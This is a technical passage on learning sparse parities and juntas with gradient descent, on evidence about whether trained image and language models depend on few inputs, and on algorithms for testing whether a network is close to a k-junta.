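Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once rather than searching through sets of inputs, so the weights on the relevant inputs have to receive different updates from the rest. We can compute the first update for a single hidden unit. Suppose the inputs y and the label F are written as signs, as in the Fourier expansion above, and the unit adds a · max(0, w·y + b) to the network's output. The unit is active when w·y + b is positive. If the output starts near zero and the loss is the squared error, the first update changes each weight w_j in proportion to the average of F · y_j, with examples on which the unit is inactive counted as zero.

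When F is the parity of the k inputs in S, the product F · y_j is also a parity. If j is in S, the two copies of y_j cancel and leave a parity of k − 1 inputs. If j is not in S, the result is a parity of k + 1 inputs. The update for y_j therefore measures how strongly the unit's activity correlates with that parity. The correlation is larger for the smaller parity, and only this difference distinguishes the inputs in S from the others.

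The table shows its size for 101 inputs, when all weights start equal and the bias is zero. The last column gives the number of examples at which the signal on a relevant weight equals one standard deviation of the sampling noise.

| Inputs in the parity | Average push on a relevant weight | Average push on an irrelevant weight | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 3 million |
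| 6 | 0.00001 | 0.0000007 | 3 billion |

Reliably separating the four relevant weights from the other 97 takes several times more examples. For a parity of k out of d inputs, the average gradient on a relevant weight shrinks like d^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows like d^(k−1). If k is odd, this unit would receive no signal and would need a different bias.

In 2022, Boaz Barak, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sparse parities. They found that SGD learned small instances after about d^O(k) steps, close to the statistical-query limit. The training curves stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. They showed that SGD was making steady progress on the relevant weights during the flat period, rather than searching at random for the right set of inputs, but this progress didn't show in the loss.

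The improvement comes late because a parity depends on all of its inputs at once. While the weights are small, the parity term in a smooth unit's output is roughly proportional to the product of the k relevant weights. With four relevant inputs, weights at a quarter of their final size give 1/256 of the final term, and weights at half their size give 1/16, so most of the visible improvement comes in the last doubling. A network stopped during the plateau would predict no better than chance, even though its weights already contained information about S.

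The running example is much easier, because its expansion contains y61 as a term by itself, with coefficient ½. Suppose a unit has a positive bias and is always active at first. In the first step, its weight on x61 receives a push of ½, and the weights on the other 99 inputs, including x7 and x23, receive none on average. Once w61 is large enough to decide whether the unit is active, the unit responds only to examples with y61 = 1. On those examples the label does correlate with x7 and x23, so each of their weights receives an average push of ¼. In effect, gradient descent has carried out the basic step of Mossel and colleagues' algorithm.

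Emmanuel Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz turned this into a general theory in 2022 and 2023. For any ordering of the terms in a function's Fourier expansion, we can count how many new inputs each term adds to those before it. The function's leap is the largest of these counts, under the ordering that makes that largest count smallest. The running example has leap 1 because its terms can be ordered as y61, y7·y61, y23·y61 and then the last term, which adds no new inputs. A parity of three has leap 3, and so does y1 + y1·y2·y3·y4. Functions with leap 1 build up like a staircase, and in 2022 they showed that, with few exceptions, these are the functions a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. In 2023 they conjectured a running time of about d^L for leap L, with a minimum of d², and proved a version of this for Gaussian inputs.

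An AND of k inputs also has leap 1, because its expansion contains every possible term. Therefore, k alone is a poor predictor of whether training will succeed. A network can learn an AND of eight inputs more easily than a parity of five if the training data includes enough examples in which the AND is true.

The leap also helps explain why Boix-Adserà's networks learned random decision trees of depth 5 from a million examples. Most nodes at the bottom of such a tree test an input that no other node tests. If the two labels below that node differ, the input has a single-input term with coefficient 1/16, and larger terms add the inputs on the path above it one at a time. The experiments show that networks learn juntas that are easy for gradient descent. A tree that computed a parity of five inputs would have been a much harder test.

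Uniform inputs are also close to the worst case. Suppose each input is +1 in 75 per cent of examples instead of half, so that its average is 0.5. The label of a three-input parity now has a covariance of 0.19 with each relevant input and still none with the others, and a few hundred examples are enough to detect the difference. Cornacchia and colleagues cite proofs that parities and juntas become much easier to learn under such shifted distributions. Inputs in real data are rarely balanced, so the hardness results for uniform examples may overstate how hard a parity would be to learn in practice.

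### Data that change one input at a time

Cornacchia and colleagues changed the order of the examples instead of their distribution. Their training data come from a lazy random walk that starts at a uniformly random string of d signs. At each step, the walk picks one input at random and flips it with probability ½. Each example on its own is still uniformly distributed, but consecutive examples differ in at most one input.

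If the label changes between two consecutive examples, the input that flipped must be relevant. For a parity, every flip of a relevant input changes the label, so recording those flips is enough to find S. With 100 inputs and a parity of three, this takes about 370 steps on average, and the number of steps grows in proportion to d for any fixed k. It is harder to determine whether SGD will pick up the same information without being programmed to.

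It does with a suitable loss. The temporal-difference loss compares the change in the label between consecutive examples, ΔF, with the change in the network's output, ΔN:

α/2 · (ΔF − ΔN)² + (1 − α)/2 · (F − N)².

With α = 0 this is the ordinary squared error, and with α = 1 only the changes count. Cornacchia and colleagues train a two-layer network in two phases. In the first, they set every first-layer weight to zero and make a single update with α = 1, using a batch whose size is proportional to d. Then they freeze these weights, draw new random biases, and train the second layer with α = 0 and a small penalty on large weights.

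The theorem guarantees that, for any fixed k, the network has a small average squared error on uniform examples, with high probability, after a number of steps proportional to d up to logarithmic factors. Comparable methods need d^Ω(k) steps when the examples are independent and uniform. The constant hidden in the linear bound depends exponentially on k and steeply on the accuracy. It also depends on the smallest influence of any relevant input, because an input that almost never changes the label is hard to detect from the walk. The requirement that this influence not be too small limits which real-valued functions the theorem covers, but a Boolean k-junta always meets it, because each relevant input has influence at least 1/2^(k−1).

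The first update shows why this works. It changes each weight w_j in proportion to the sum of ΔF · Δy_j over the batch. If input j is irrelevant, every term is zero, because when y_j changes, no other input does, so the label stays the same. If j belongs to a parity, the terms are +4 and −4 in about equal numbers. Their expected average is zero, so a correlation test would not detect j, but their sum over a finite batch is usually nonzero, which gives the relevant weights random nonzero values.

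Under the theorem's settings, the irrelevant weights start at zero, receive an update of exactly zero, and do not change afterwards. The trained network is therefore exactly a k-junta, even before its output is thresholded. A moderately small average error then guarantees a correct truth table. For example, if the network depends on only three inputs, each of the eight rows covers an eighth of all examples, so a wrong sign on any row would add at least 1/8 to the average squared error. If the error is below 1/8, the thresholded network is right on all 2^100 examples.

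The advantage depends on the method as well as the data. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent with large batches and an ordinary loss, such as the squared error, gains almost nothing from the walk. Their experiments suggest that training with small batches and the squared error sometimes does benefit. Real sequences differ from the walk because many inputs change together between two frames of a video or two visits to a doctor, so a change in the label doesn't point to a single input. Changes to one input at a time are more typical of queries, which an investigator can make after training.

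### Why a trained network is usually only nearly a junta

Most networks start from random weights and learn from independent examples. An irrelevant input therefore has a nonzero weight from the beginning, and the gradient does not systematically remove it. Each update also adds sampling noise to that weight. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at every step, reduces both the initial weight and the accumulated noise, but each new batch adds more noise.

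If a unit in the running example is always active and its weights start at zero, one update on a batch of 10,000 independent examples moves the weight on x61 by about 0.5 and each of the other 99 weights by a random amount of about 0.01. On a random example, those 99 weights together contribute about 0.1 to the weighted sum, so the sign of the sum follows x61 except about once in four million examples. In the worst case, their contributions all oppose that of x61 and total about 0.8, which is enough to change the sign. After one step, the sign of the sum is therefore extremely close to a 1-junta, but not exactly one.

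A batch of more than about 25,000 would bring the worst case below 0.5 as well. The gap widens as d grows, because the batch has to be large compared with d to keep the noise small on typical examples, but large compared with d² to keep it small on every example. Ordinary training doesn't need the larger batch, because examples on which all the leftovers line up almost never occur in the training data.

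Whether such leftovers matter after training depends on their size relative to the margin, the distance between the output and the threshold. Suppose a network has learned the running example, and its three relevant inputs put the output at +4 or −4, with the threshold at 0. If the output is a log-odds, as in most classifiers, a margin of 4 corresponds to a predicted probability of 98 per cent. Each of the other 97 inputs, written as ±1, shifts the output slightly up or down.

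If no shift exceeds 0.03, the total shift is at most 97 × 0.03 = 2.91, which is less than 4, so the sign of the output never changes. The thresholded function is therefore exactly a 3-junta, and the eight-row table is right on every example, even though the raw output depends on all 100 inputs.

If the shifts can reach 0.05, their total can reach 4.85, and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose every shift is exactly 0.05. The irrelevant inputs then overturn the label when at least 89 of the 97 push against it, which happens with probability about 10^−18 on a uniformly random example. Any one of the 97 can be the deciding input, so all 100 inputs are relevant by the strict definition. If the shifts are unequal but none exceeds 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, still puts the probability of overturning the label below 10^−14.

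Random testing is very unlikely to reveal the difference between these two networks. At a million evaluations per second, the first failure of the second network would take about 30,000 years to find, on average. Yet the network fails on more than a trillion of the 2^100 inputs, and someone who knows the signs of the shifts can write one down immediately. Ruling out such failures takes an argument about the weights that covers all inputs. Once a network has leftovers, average error can rule out even a single wrong example only if it is below 2^−100, whereas 1/8 was enough for the network trained on the random walk.

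The calculation also works when the effects of the inputs aren't additive. The shift is then half of the largest change that flipping one irrelevant input can cause, whatever the values of the others, and the margin is measured from the average output over all settings of the irrelevant inputs. On average, a random setting differs from the worst one in half of the irrelevant inputs, so the worst output is still at most 97 shifts away from the average. The probability bound also still holds. However, the largest change is hard to find, since in a deep network it may occur only at a rare combination of values.

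More irrelevant inputs make exact dependence harder to achieve. With a margin of 4, each shift has to stay below 0.041 if there are 97 irrelevant inputs, and below 0.004 if there are 997. Training for longer may raise the margin, but this doesn't help if the leftover shifts grow by the same factor, because multiplying the whole output by a positive constant doesn't change its sign.

Influence clearly separates the two kinds of relevance in this example. The three inputs the task needs have influences of at least about ½. Each of the other 97 has an influence of about 10^−18 when all shifts are 0.05. For most purposes, an analyst would want to keep the three and ignore the rest.

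Those tiny probabilities hold only when the inputs are independent. Suppose the 97 irrelevant inputs were background pixels that brighten and darken together, and their shifts all had the same sign. Their total shift would then be +4.85 or −4.85 on every image. If the brightness were also unrelated to the label, the network would be wrong on half of the images.

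## Whether networks trained on natural data depend on few inputs

The networks in Boix-Adserà's experiments learned labels that came from a junta. With photographs, film reviews or customer records, nobody chose the labelling function, and a trained network might use three inputs or all of them. It is unlikely to depend strictly on only a few, because ordinary training leaves small weights on inputs the task doesn't need. It could still be close to a small junta, or a few inputs, possibly different ones each time, could determine its output on each example. Most experiments address only one of these two weaker claims.

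### One simple feature among many

The clearest evidence that a network can be close to a junta comes from data with a shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly, but some need a more complicated rule than others. A single cut separates the two classes along the simple feature, while along each complex feature the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs several cuts. One version of the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

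To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of them, replacing their values with values from other, random examples. This breaks the link to the label but keeps each value realistic. They measured how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the separation to 0.5, while scrambling all 249 complex features left it at 1. The networks did learn the complex features when the simple one was absent.

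The networks ignored the complex features even when this made them less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95 per cent of labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got 94 to 95 per cent of test examples right. Four convolutional networks also relied on the simple feature in images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. They used the digit, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the photographs apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs to use.

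These networks are close to 1-juntas, but only in suitable coordinates. Shah and colleagues rotated the synthetic data at random before training, so the simple feature was a weighted sum of all the numbers the network received. The network was therefore close to a linear 1-junta, in the terms used above. In the stacked images, the relevant block was half the picture, or 1,024 pixels. The dependence is also approximate. For a network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues prove that the weights on pure noise inputs end up small compared with the weight on the simple feature, but not that they are zero.

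It is harder to say how often natural data contain such a shortcut, because an ordinary photograph has no labelled block that an experimenter can scramble. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a feature.

### A twentieth of the pixels

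Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They masked each image one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its original answer, until 5 per cent of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left.

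ResNet18, trained on full images, scored 95.2 per cent on full test images and 94.8 per cent on the 51-pixel versions. When the 51 pixels were chosen at random, it scored 10 per cent, which is chance. Four people who looked at the selected pixels averaged 19 per cent. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9 per cent of an image to reach 90 per cent confidence.

The selection runs separately on each image and keeps different pixels each time, so these results imply that many pixels are relevant, not that ResNet18 is a junta on 51 pixels. Carter and colleagues also looked for minimal subsets, in which masking any remaining pixel lowers the network's confidence below a fixed threshold. Every pixel in a minimal subset is therefore relevant to whether the confidence reaches the threshold, and the relevant set includes the union of the minimal subsets of all images.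 If twenty images had non-overlapping minimal subsets of 50 pixels each, 1,000 of the 1,024 pixels would be relevant.

Carter and colleagues tested the subsets with only one fill-in, the average colour of the dataset, rather than with every possible value, so the subsets are not quite sufficient reasons either. Suppose 51 pixels were a sufficient reason for "frog" in one photograph, and 51 pixels at other positions were a sufficient reason for "ship" in another. An image containing both sets would have to get both labels, which is impossible. Sufficient reasons for different classes must therefore share at least one pixel position, with a different colour in each.

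Carter and colleagues gave evidence that the network's confidence on such strange images is meaningful by training new networks on the 51-pixel images alone. These networks scored 95 per cent on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 51 per cent for networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4 per cent after training on a tenth of the pixels, compared with about 77 per cent for full images.

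This answer is good but incomplete, because the network that selected the pixels had access to the whole image, and their positions may reveal how it classified the image. There are about 2^290 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, far more than needed to encode one of ten classes, which takes less than four bits. A new network could therefore learn partly from where the pixels are. The subsets also depend heavily on the network that chose them. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way, correctly classified only 25.8 per cent of the first one's subsets.

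### Small changes to every pixel

Image classifiers often change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. As Shah and colleagues recount, Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors suggested in 2014 that these examples arise because trained networks respond almost linearly to small changes.

In a linear function, many small effects can add up, as with the leftover weights above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which we can scale to between 0 and 1. Suppose the output changes at the same rate g with each value. Moving every value by 0.03 in the right direction shifts the output by 3,072 × 0.03 × g, or about 92g. Replacing ten values shifts it by at most 10g. If the margin is 50g, an almost invisible change to the whole image can alter the label, but no change to ten values can. A small junta on colour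 values could not behave this way, because changing values outside its relevant set would have no effect.

An adversarial example that faintly changes the whole image doesn't by itself prove that a network depends on many pixels. A function of only three pixels can respond so steeply to them that the faint change in those three alters the label. To tell the two cases apart, one can undo the change everywhere except on a small set of pixels and see whether the label stays wrong.

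Shah and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would fool a network on many examples, and allowed it to alter any input. More than 99 per cent of its size fell on the simple feature, so a perturbation confined to that feature would probably have worked too. This was true even in the stacked images, where the perturbation changed only a few pixels of the digit. Those networks were fragile because they relied on too little of the input. A classifier that averaged d equally good features would require a perturbation whose length grows like √d. Adversarial sensitivity is therefore evidence against a small pixel junta only when the perturbation has to be spread across many pixels.

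### Language models with half the words missing

The newer evidence mostly concerns masked inputs. Researchers take one text at a time and ask how many Fourier terms are needed to describe the network's output as a function of which words are masked. Each term represents an interaction among a set of words, and its order is the number of words in that set.

A text of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion sets of five words, far too many to check. *SPEX* borrows a technique from error-correcting codes and chooses its masks so that each large term leaves a recognisable pattern of sign changes in the outputs. The number of queries then grows only with the logarithm of the number of words. These are its averages for film reviews, scored by a small language model called DistilBERT:

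| Words in the review | Queries per review | Terms found | R² | R² with single words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 256–511 | 35,000–39,000 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

R² is the share of the output's variation over random masks that the terms explain. The perfect score in the top row means little, because a ten-word review has only 1,024 masks and the method makes more queries than that. In the bottom row, the 82 terms can involve at most about 410 words, because *SPEX* looks for terms of up to about five words. A function of fewer than half the words therefore explains 71 per cent of the variation in the score. On two question-answering tasks with Llama 3.2 3B, R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.87.

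This is evidence of closeness to a junta over the words of one text, but the approximation is loose and the junta isn't very small. R² measures errors in the score, not how often the predicted label would be wrong. A short list of low-order terms also doesn't guarantee that few inputs matter. A plain sum over all the words has only order-1 terms, yet it depends on every word. Such sums explain 59 per cent of the variation in the longest reviews.

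In one question with 128 sentences of background, the strongest third-order interaction that *SPEX* found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. But models often depend on inputs that should be irrelevant. Llama 3.2 3B answered a question about a trolley rolling *away* from five people, in which the right choice was to leave the lever alone. The last sentence said that pulling the lever might cause strain. Deleting it raised the model's accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent, even though it only supports the right answer.

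*ProxySPEX* needs about a tenth as many queries. For a text with 100 inputs, its experiments used 1,300 to 5,300 queries. It fits many small decision trees to the network's outputs on masked inputs, then calculates the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full fit.

Trees work well here because the interactions are nested. When *ProxySPEX* examined the strongest terms on two tasks, dropping one word from a term gave another of the strongest terms more than 80 per cent of the time. The nesting is unlikely to be an artefact of the trees, because these terms came from the original *SPEX* method, which assumes only that there are few large terms. Nesting resembles the staircase structure that gradient descent learns easily. A simulation in the paper confirmed that trees do badly on functions without nested interactions, such as parities.

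A more serious problem is that a random mask removes about half the text. For a 1,000-word review, it almost always leaves between 450 and 550 words, with placeholders for the rest. A set of terms can fit the model's outputs on these fragments well and still mispredict its output on the complete review, which is the only version anyone would normally give the model.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, defend masking because classifiers are often used on partly hidden objects in practice. They argue that a well-trained network should cope with missing parts and become more confident as more becomes visible. They tested this on 1,000 sentences with three language models, and average confidence rose steadily with the number of visible words in 85 to 90 per cent of cases. This is reasonable support for masking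 a few words, but weaker support for masking half of them, because texts with half their words missing are much rarer in practice than half-hidden objects.

### Every mask of ten inputs

Ren and colleagues, in Quanshi Zhang's group, test every way of masking about ten inputs. They describe the output as a sum of AND interactions, each contributing only when all its words are visible. Ten words allow 1,024 such interactions. In the three language models, an average of 29 to 51 interactions had an effect larger than 5 per cent of the strongest one's.

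*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) extended this to newer language models with up to 14 billion parameters, image classifiers and a network for 3D shapes. It also added OR interactions, which contribute when at least one of their inputs is visible. The average number of interactions with a noticeable effect was between 10 and 79, depending on the model, and the strongest 100 reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997.

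The method fits much better than *SPEX*, but its task is also much easier. It can choose from about 2,000 interactions to match only 1,024 outputs. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided the network's early features into 25 blocks and masked only the ten most active, leaving the other 15 unchanged. They acknowledge that the resulting formula is not fully equivalent to the network's function.

Here too, a small number of AND interactions doesn't mean that few inputs are relevant, but a large number sets a minimum on how many are. Five words have only 31 non-empty subsets, so 51 AND interactions in a ten-word sentence must involve at least six of the words.

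The number of interactions also depends on which kind one counts. A parity of k inputs is a single Fourier term, but writing it as a sum of ANDs takes 2^k − 1 terms. Ren and colleagues list parity as a case where their interactions are not sparse, and consider it untypical of real classification tasks.

Researchers also disagree about how to handle noise. The effect of an AND interaction among s inputs is a sum of 2^s outputs with alternating signs, so if the outputs have independent noise of equal variance, the noise in the sum has 2^s times that variance. For ten inputs, that is a factor of 1,024. *SPEX* reports that an earlier algorithm based on ANDs failed in practice for this reason, and uses Fourier terms to avoid the problem. Zhang's group instead estimates a small noise term and removes it first. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction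 Representations* (2025) justifies this step by the sensitivity of high-order interactions to noise. The step is sensible, but it makes the scarcity of high-order interactions depend partly on how much of the output the analyst treats as noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the same interactions recur across examples. They marked nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, in each of 50 photographs of people wearing glasses. A list of 100 common interactions covered, on average, 83 per cent of the noticeable ones in a photograph. With nine parts marked in each of 100 motorbike images, the figure was 69 per cent. Named parts are therefore much better candidates than pixels for a table that works on many images, although someone first has to find the parts in each image.

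Whether a network depends on few inputs may also change during training. In an image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained for 256 epochs (passes through the data), low-order interactions, which involve few inputs, strengthened first, and higher-order ones grew again once the network began to overfit. More than 70 per cent of the single-input effects also appeared in a network trained on different images, compared with about a third of the positive sixth-order effects. A network stopped early is therefore likely to have a simpler description than the same network after long training.

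### Which claim holds for which data

Tabular data should be the most favourable case, because a network can ignore a useless column in every row, but there is little direct evidence. Ren and colleagues trained a five-layer network on a table about television news and found an average of 54 noticeable interactions out of 1,024. By the same count as for the sentences, a row with 54 interactions involves at least six of the ten inputs. This doesn't show how accurate a truth table over three or four columns would be.

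| Data and coordinates | Close to a small junta? | Do a few inputs settle each example? |
|---|---|---|
| Data with a simple, reliable shortcut; features or blocks | Yes, in Shah and colleagues' tests | Yes, on realistic examples |
| Natural photographs; pixels | Unlikely, because the important pixels move | Often, with one fill-in colour |
| One text; visible or masked words | Loosely, and often with hundreds of words | Sometimes, as in the three-sentence example |
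| Tables; columns | Plausible, but little tested | Unclear |

None of these experiments shows exact dependence on a few inputs, which Boix-Adserà's junta theorem requires. A network trained on natural data may still depend on only a few inputs if some error is allowed, and the most promising data for testing this is a table with many irrelevant columns.

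## Testing whether a network is close to a junta

An investigator who can run a network on examples of their choice can test whether only a few inputs matter without first identifying them. An ε-tester for k-juntas does this for any function f. It accepts with probability at least 2/3 if f is a k-junta, and rejects with probability at least 2/3 if f is ε-far from every k-junta, meaning that every k-junta disagrees with f on at least a fraction ε of examples. If f is neither, the tester may give either answer.

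### Re-drawing the inputs in blocks

The tester that Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, introduced works like this:

1. Put each of the d inputs into one of s blocks at random. All blocks start open.
2. Draw a random example x. Make a second example x′ by drawing fresh values for every input in an open block and copying the others from x. Run the network on both.
3. If the outputs differ, find one open block that contains a relevant input, and close it.
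4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 12(k + 1)/ε rounds. Reject as soon as k + 1 blocks are closed, and otherwise accept.

Step 3 uses bisection. The tester builds a third example that takes half of the open blocks from x′ and everything else from x. Its output is a single bit, so it differs from exactly one of the two earlier outputs. The tester keeps the third example and the earlier one whose output differs from it. These two differ in only half as many blocks, and the tester repeats the halving until one block is left. With 100 blocks this takes at most seven queries.

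Suppose we run the tester with k = 2 on the running example, (x7 AND x23) XOR x61, and give each input its own block. At first the outputs differ in half of the rounds. If the first bisection finds x61, fresh values for the other inputs change the output only when they change x7 AND x23, which happens in 3/8 of rounds. If the tester finds x7 next, only x23 is left, and the output changes in a quarter of rounds. The tester finds this third input after about nine rounds in total, on average, and rejects.

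A k-junta always passes the test. Each bisection ends with two examples that differ only in one block and have different outputs, so that block must contain a relevant input. The blocks don't overlap, so if a function has at most k relevant inputs, the test can't find k + 1 such blocks. A rejection therefore proves that the function is not a k-junta, and anyone can check this by running the network on the k + 1 final pairs.

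To see why the tester detects a function f that is far from every k-junta, suppose first that each input has its own block, and let J be the set of closed inputs. The re-draw rate is the probability that drawing fresh values for all inputs outside J changes the output. (For a single input, this is half its influence, because a fresh bit equals the old one half the time.) Let g be the junta that returns the more common value of f for each setting of J. If the less common value has share p, g is wrong on a fraction p of the examples with that setting. Two independent draws of the other inputs give different outputs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least p because p is at most 1/2. Averaged over all settings, the error of g is therefore at most the re-draw rate.

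So if f is ε-far from every k-junta, the re-draw rate stays at or above ε until the tester has found more than k relevant inputs. Until then, each round has at least an ε chance of finding a new one, so finding k + 1 of them takes at most (k + 1)/ε rounds on average.

Because inputs can share a block, a function of many inputs could pass the test if they all landed in k blocks. Blais proves that this is unlikely when there are enough blocks. Fourier terms with more than 2k inputs almost never fit into k blocks. In the shorter terms, only a few inputs carry much weight, and these almost certainly land in different blocks. The remaining inputs are spread too evenly for any block to collect much weight. With probability at least 5/6, the re-draw rate stays at or above ε/2.

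### What the test costs

For k = 5 and ε = 0.01, the tester runs at most 12 × 6/0.01 = 7,200 rounds of two queries each, or 14,400 queries. Blais's proof uses 10²⁰k⁹/ε⁵ blocks, about 2 × 10³⁶ here, so each of the six bisections takes up to 121 queries, which adds at most 726. In general, the number of queries is of order k/ε + k log k and does not depend on the number of inputs, d.

In practice, 10³⁶ blocks are unnecessary. A network with 100 inputs can have one block per input, and the six bisections then take at most 42 queries. With a million inputs, they take at most 120. Fewer rounds are also enough. With one block per input, 1,200 rounds have a 98 per cent chance of detecting a function that is 0.01-far from every 5-junta.

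In 2004, Eldar Fischer and four colleagues published the first tester whose number of queries does not depend on d. It makes on the order of k²(log k)²/ε queries, according to *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* (2017). The tester checks each of about k² blocks separately and accepts if at most k of them affect the output, according to the draft survey *Testing Juntas*. Blais's tester needs fewer queries because it re-draws all the open blocks together.

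For small k, *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) gives a tester that needs even fewer queries, on the order of k·2^k + 1/ε. One way to see why this works is that every relevant input of a k-junta has influence at least 1/2^(k−1), so about k·2^k queries should be enough to find them all. After that, a single further change in the output is good evidence that the function is not a k-junta. If the function is ε-far from every k-junta, such a change takes only about 1/ε rounds to appear.

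Blais's tester also works when the inputs are biased, as long as they are independent. Columns of real data are usually correlated, but *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) proves that k/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough even when distance is measured under an unknown distribution. The tester has to choose its queries based on earlier answers, because a tester that fixes all its queries in advance needs on the order of 2^(k/3) of them.

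### Networks that are only nearly juntas

The tester's guarantee does not cover functions that are only close to a junta, and a trained network is usually close at best. Suppose a network agrees with a 3-junta on all but 0.1 per cent of examples, scattered at random. It is ten times closer to a 3-junta than ε = 0.01 requires. After the tester has identified the three important inputs, fresh values for the other 97 still change the output in about 0.2 per cent of rounds. That is nearly ten changes over 4,800 rounds, and the tester rejects the network at the first one.

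Raising k does not solve the problem. In *Testing Juntas*, an encyclopedia entry that shares the survey's title, Blais suggests estimating how many inputs matter by running the test with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it accepts. But the number of rounds grows with k, and at k = 64 the tester runs 78,000 rounds and finds about 150 changes, far more than it needs to close 65 inputs. Because of the scattered exceptions, it would keep rejecting until k passed 100, and its answer would then be meaningless.

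A tolerant tester has two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. With probability at least 2/3, it must accept any function that is ε₁-close to some k-junta and reject any function that is ε₂-far from every k-junta. The ordinary tester is the special case ε₁ = 0. With ε₁ = 0.002 and ε₂ = 0.01, a tolerant tester would have to accept the network above. Tolerant testing is nearly the same task as estimating the distance to the nearest k-junta, and *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024) uses both formulations.

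Testing whether a network is close to a k-junta takes many more queries as k grows. A tester that fixes its queries in advance needs about 2^√k of them, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and a known algorithm achieves this. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2025; presented at STOC 2026) reduces the number of queries to about 2^(k^(1/3)) by choosing later queries based on earlier answers.

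The connection in the title is to a different problem, finding an AND of inputs that predicts noisy labels nearly as well as the best AND. Both problems amount to choosing a set of inputs. For juntas, suppose a Fourier term is drawn at random with probability equal to its squared coefficient. A good set of k inputs usually contains every input in that term. In the running example, {7, 61} contains every input in two of the four equally likely terms. For ANDs, an example satisfies the AND when every chosen input is 1, so all of the example's zeros must be among the inputs left out. Chen and colleagues use related ideas to speed up both tasks.

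Nobody knows whether the exponential growth is necessary. Tal and Yuan (2026) point out in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* that no one has proved that the number of queries must grow faster than a fixed power of k, even for the generous thresholds ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.49. They prove such a bound, k^Ω(log k), when both thresholds are close to 1/2. With those thresholds at k = 10, a tester would have to distinguish functions that a 10-junta can predict 60 per cent of the time from functions that no 10-junta can predict more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

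The hard functions have k hidden inputs. For each setting of those inputs, the outputs are random, except on a set of examples that all get the same random bit. Any two examples in that set differ in many positions. To detect the pattern, a tester has to query two of them with the same hidden setting, which it almost never does without knowing the hidden inputs. A quantum computer can run the same test with a number of queries polynomial in k.

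None of this is much of an obstacle for the tables of up to 256 rows considered here. A target of 99 per cent accuracy is far from Tal and Yuan's thresholds, and 2^k is small at k = 8. *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* (2025) lists an older classical tester that makes on the order of k log k/(ερ(1 − ρ)^k) queries to separate functions ρε/16-close to a k-junta from those ε-far. At k = 5, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2, the formula gives about 18,000 before its constant factor. The tester's weakness is that the first threshold is then about 0.0001, and many trained networks would not be that close to a junta.

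### What measured influences imply

An investigator who already has a candidate set J can skip the tester and re-draw every input outside J. The distance from f to the nearest junta on J is at most the re-draw rate, as shown above, and at least half of it, because 2p(1 − p) is at most 2p. The imaginary loan model has 40 columns, and k = 8. If fresh values for the 32 columns outside J change the decision in 30 of 10,000 pairs, the best table on the other eight is wrong on roughly 0.15 to 0.3 per cent of uniform examples, well within the tolerance of 1 per cent.

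The influences of single inputs give a looser estimate:

½ × (largest influence outside J) ≤ distance to the nearest junta on J ≤ ½ × (sum of the influences outside J).

The lower bound holds because a junta on J ignores any input i outside J, so if flipping i changes f, the junta must be wrong on at least one of the two examples. The upper bound holds because, as Blais proves, the re-draw rate of a set is at most the sum of the re-draw rates of its members. The lower bound also implies that no k-junta is ε-close to f if more than k inputs have influence above 2ε.

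When many inputs each have a little influence, the gap between the two bounds widens. If 97 inputs outside J have influence 0.005 each, the distance could be anything from 0.0025 to 0.24. Friedgut's theorem, that a function with low total influence is close to a junta, seems to help. Filmus and Minzer (2026), in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, state that a function with total influence at most K is ε-close to a junta on 2^O(K/ε) inputs.

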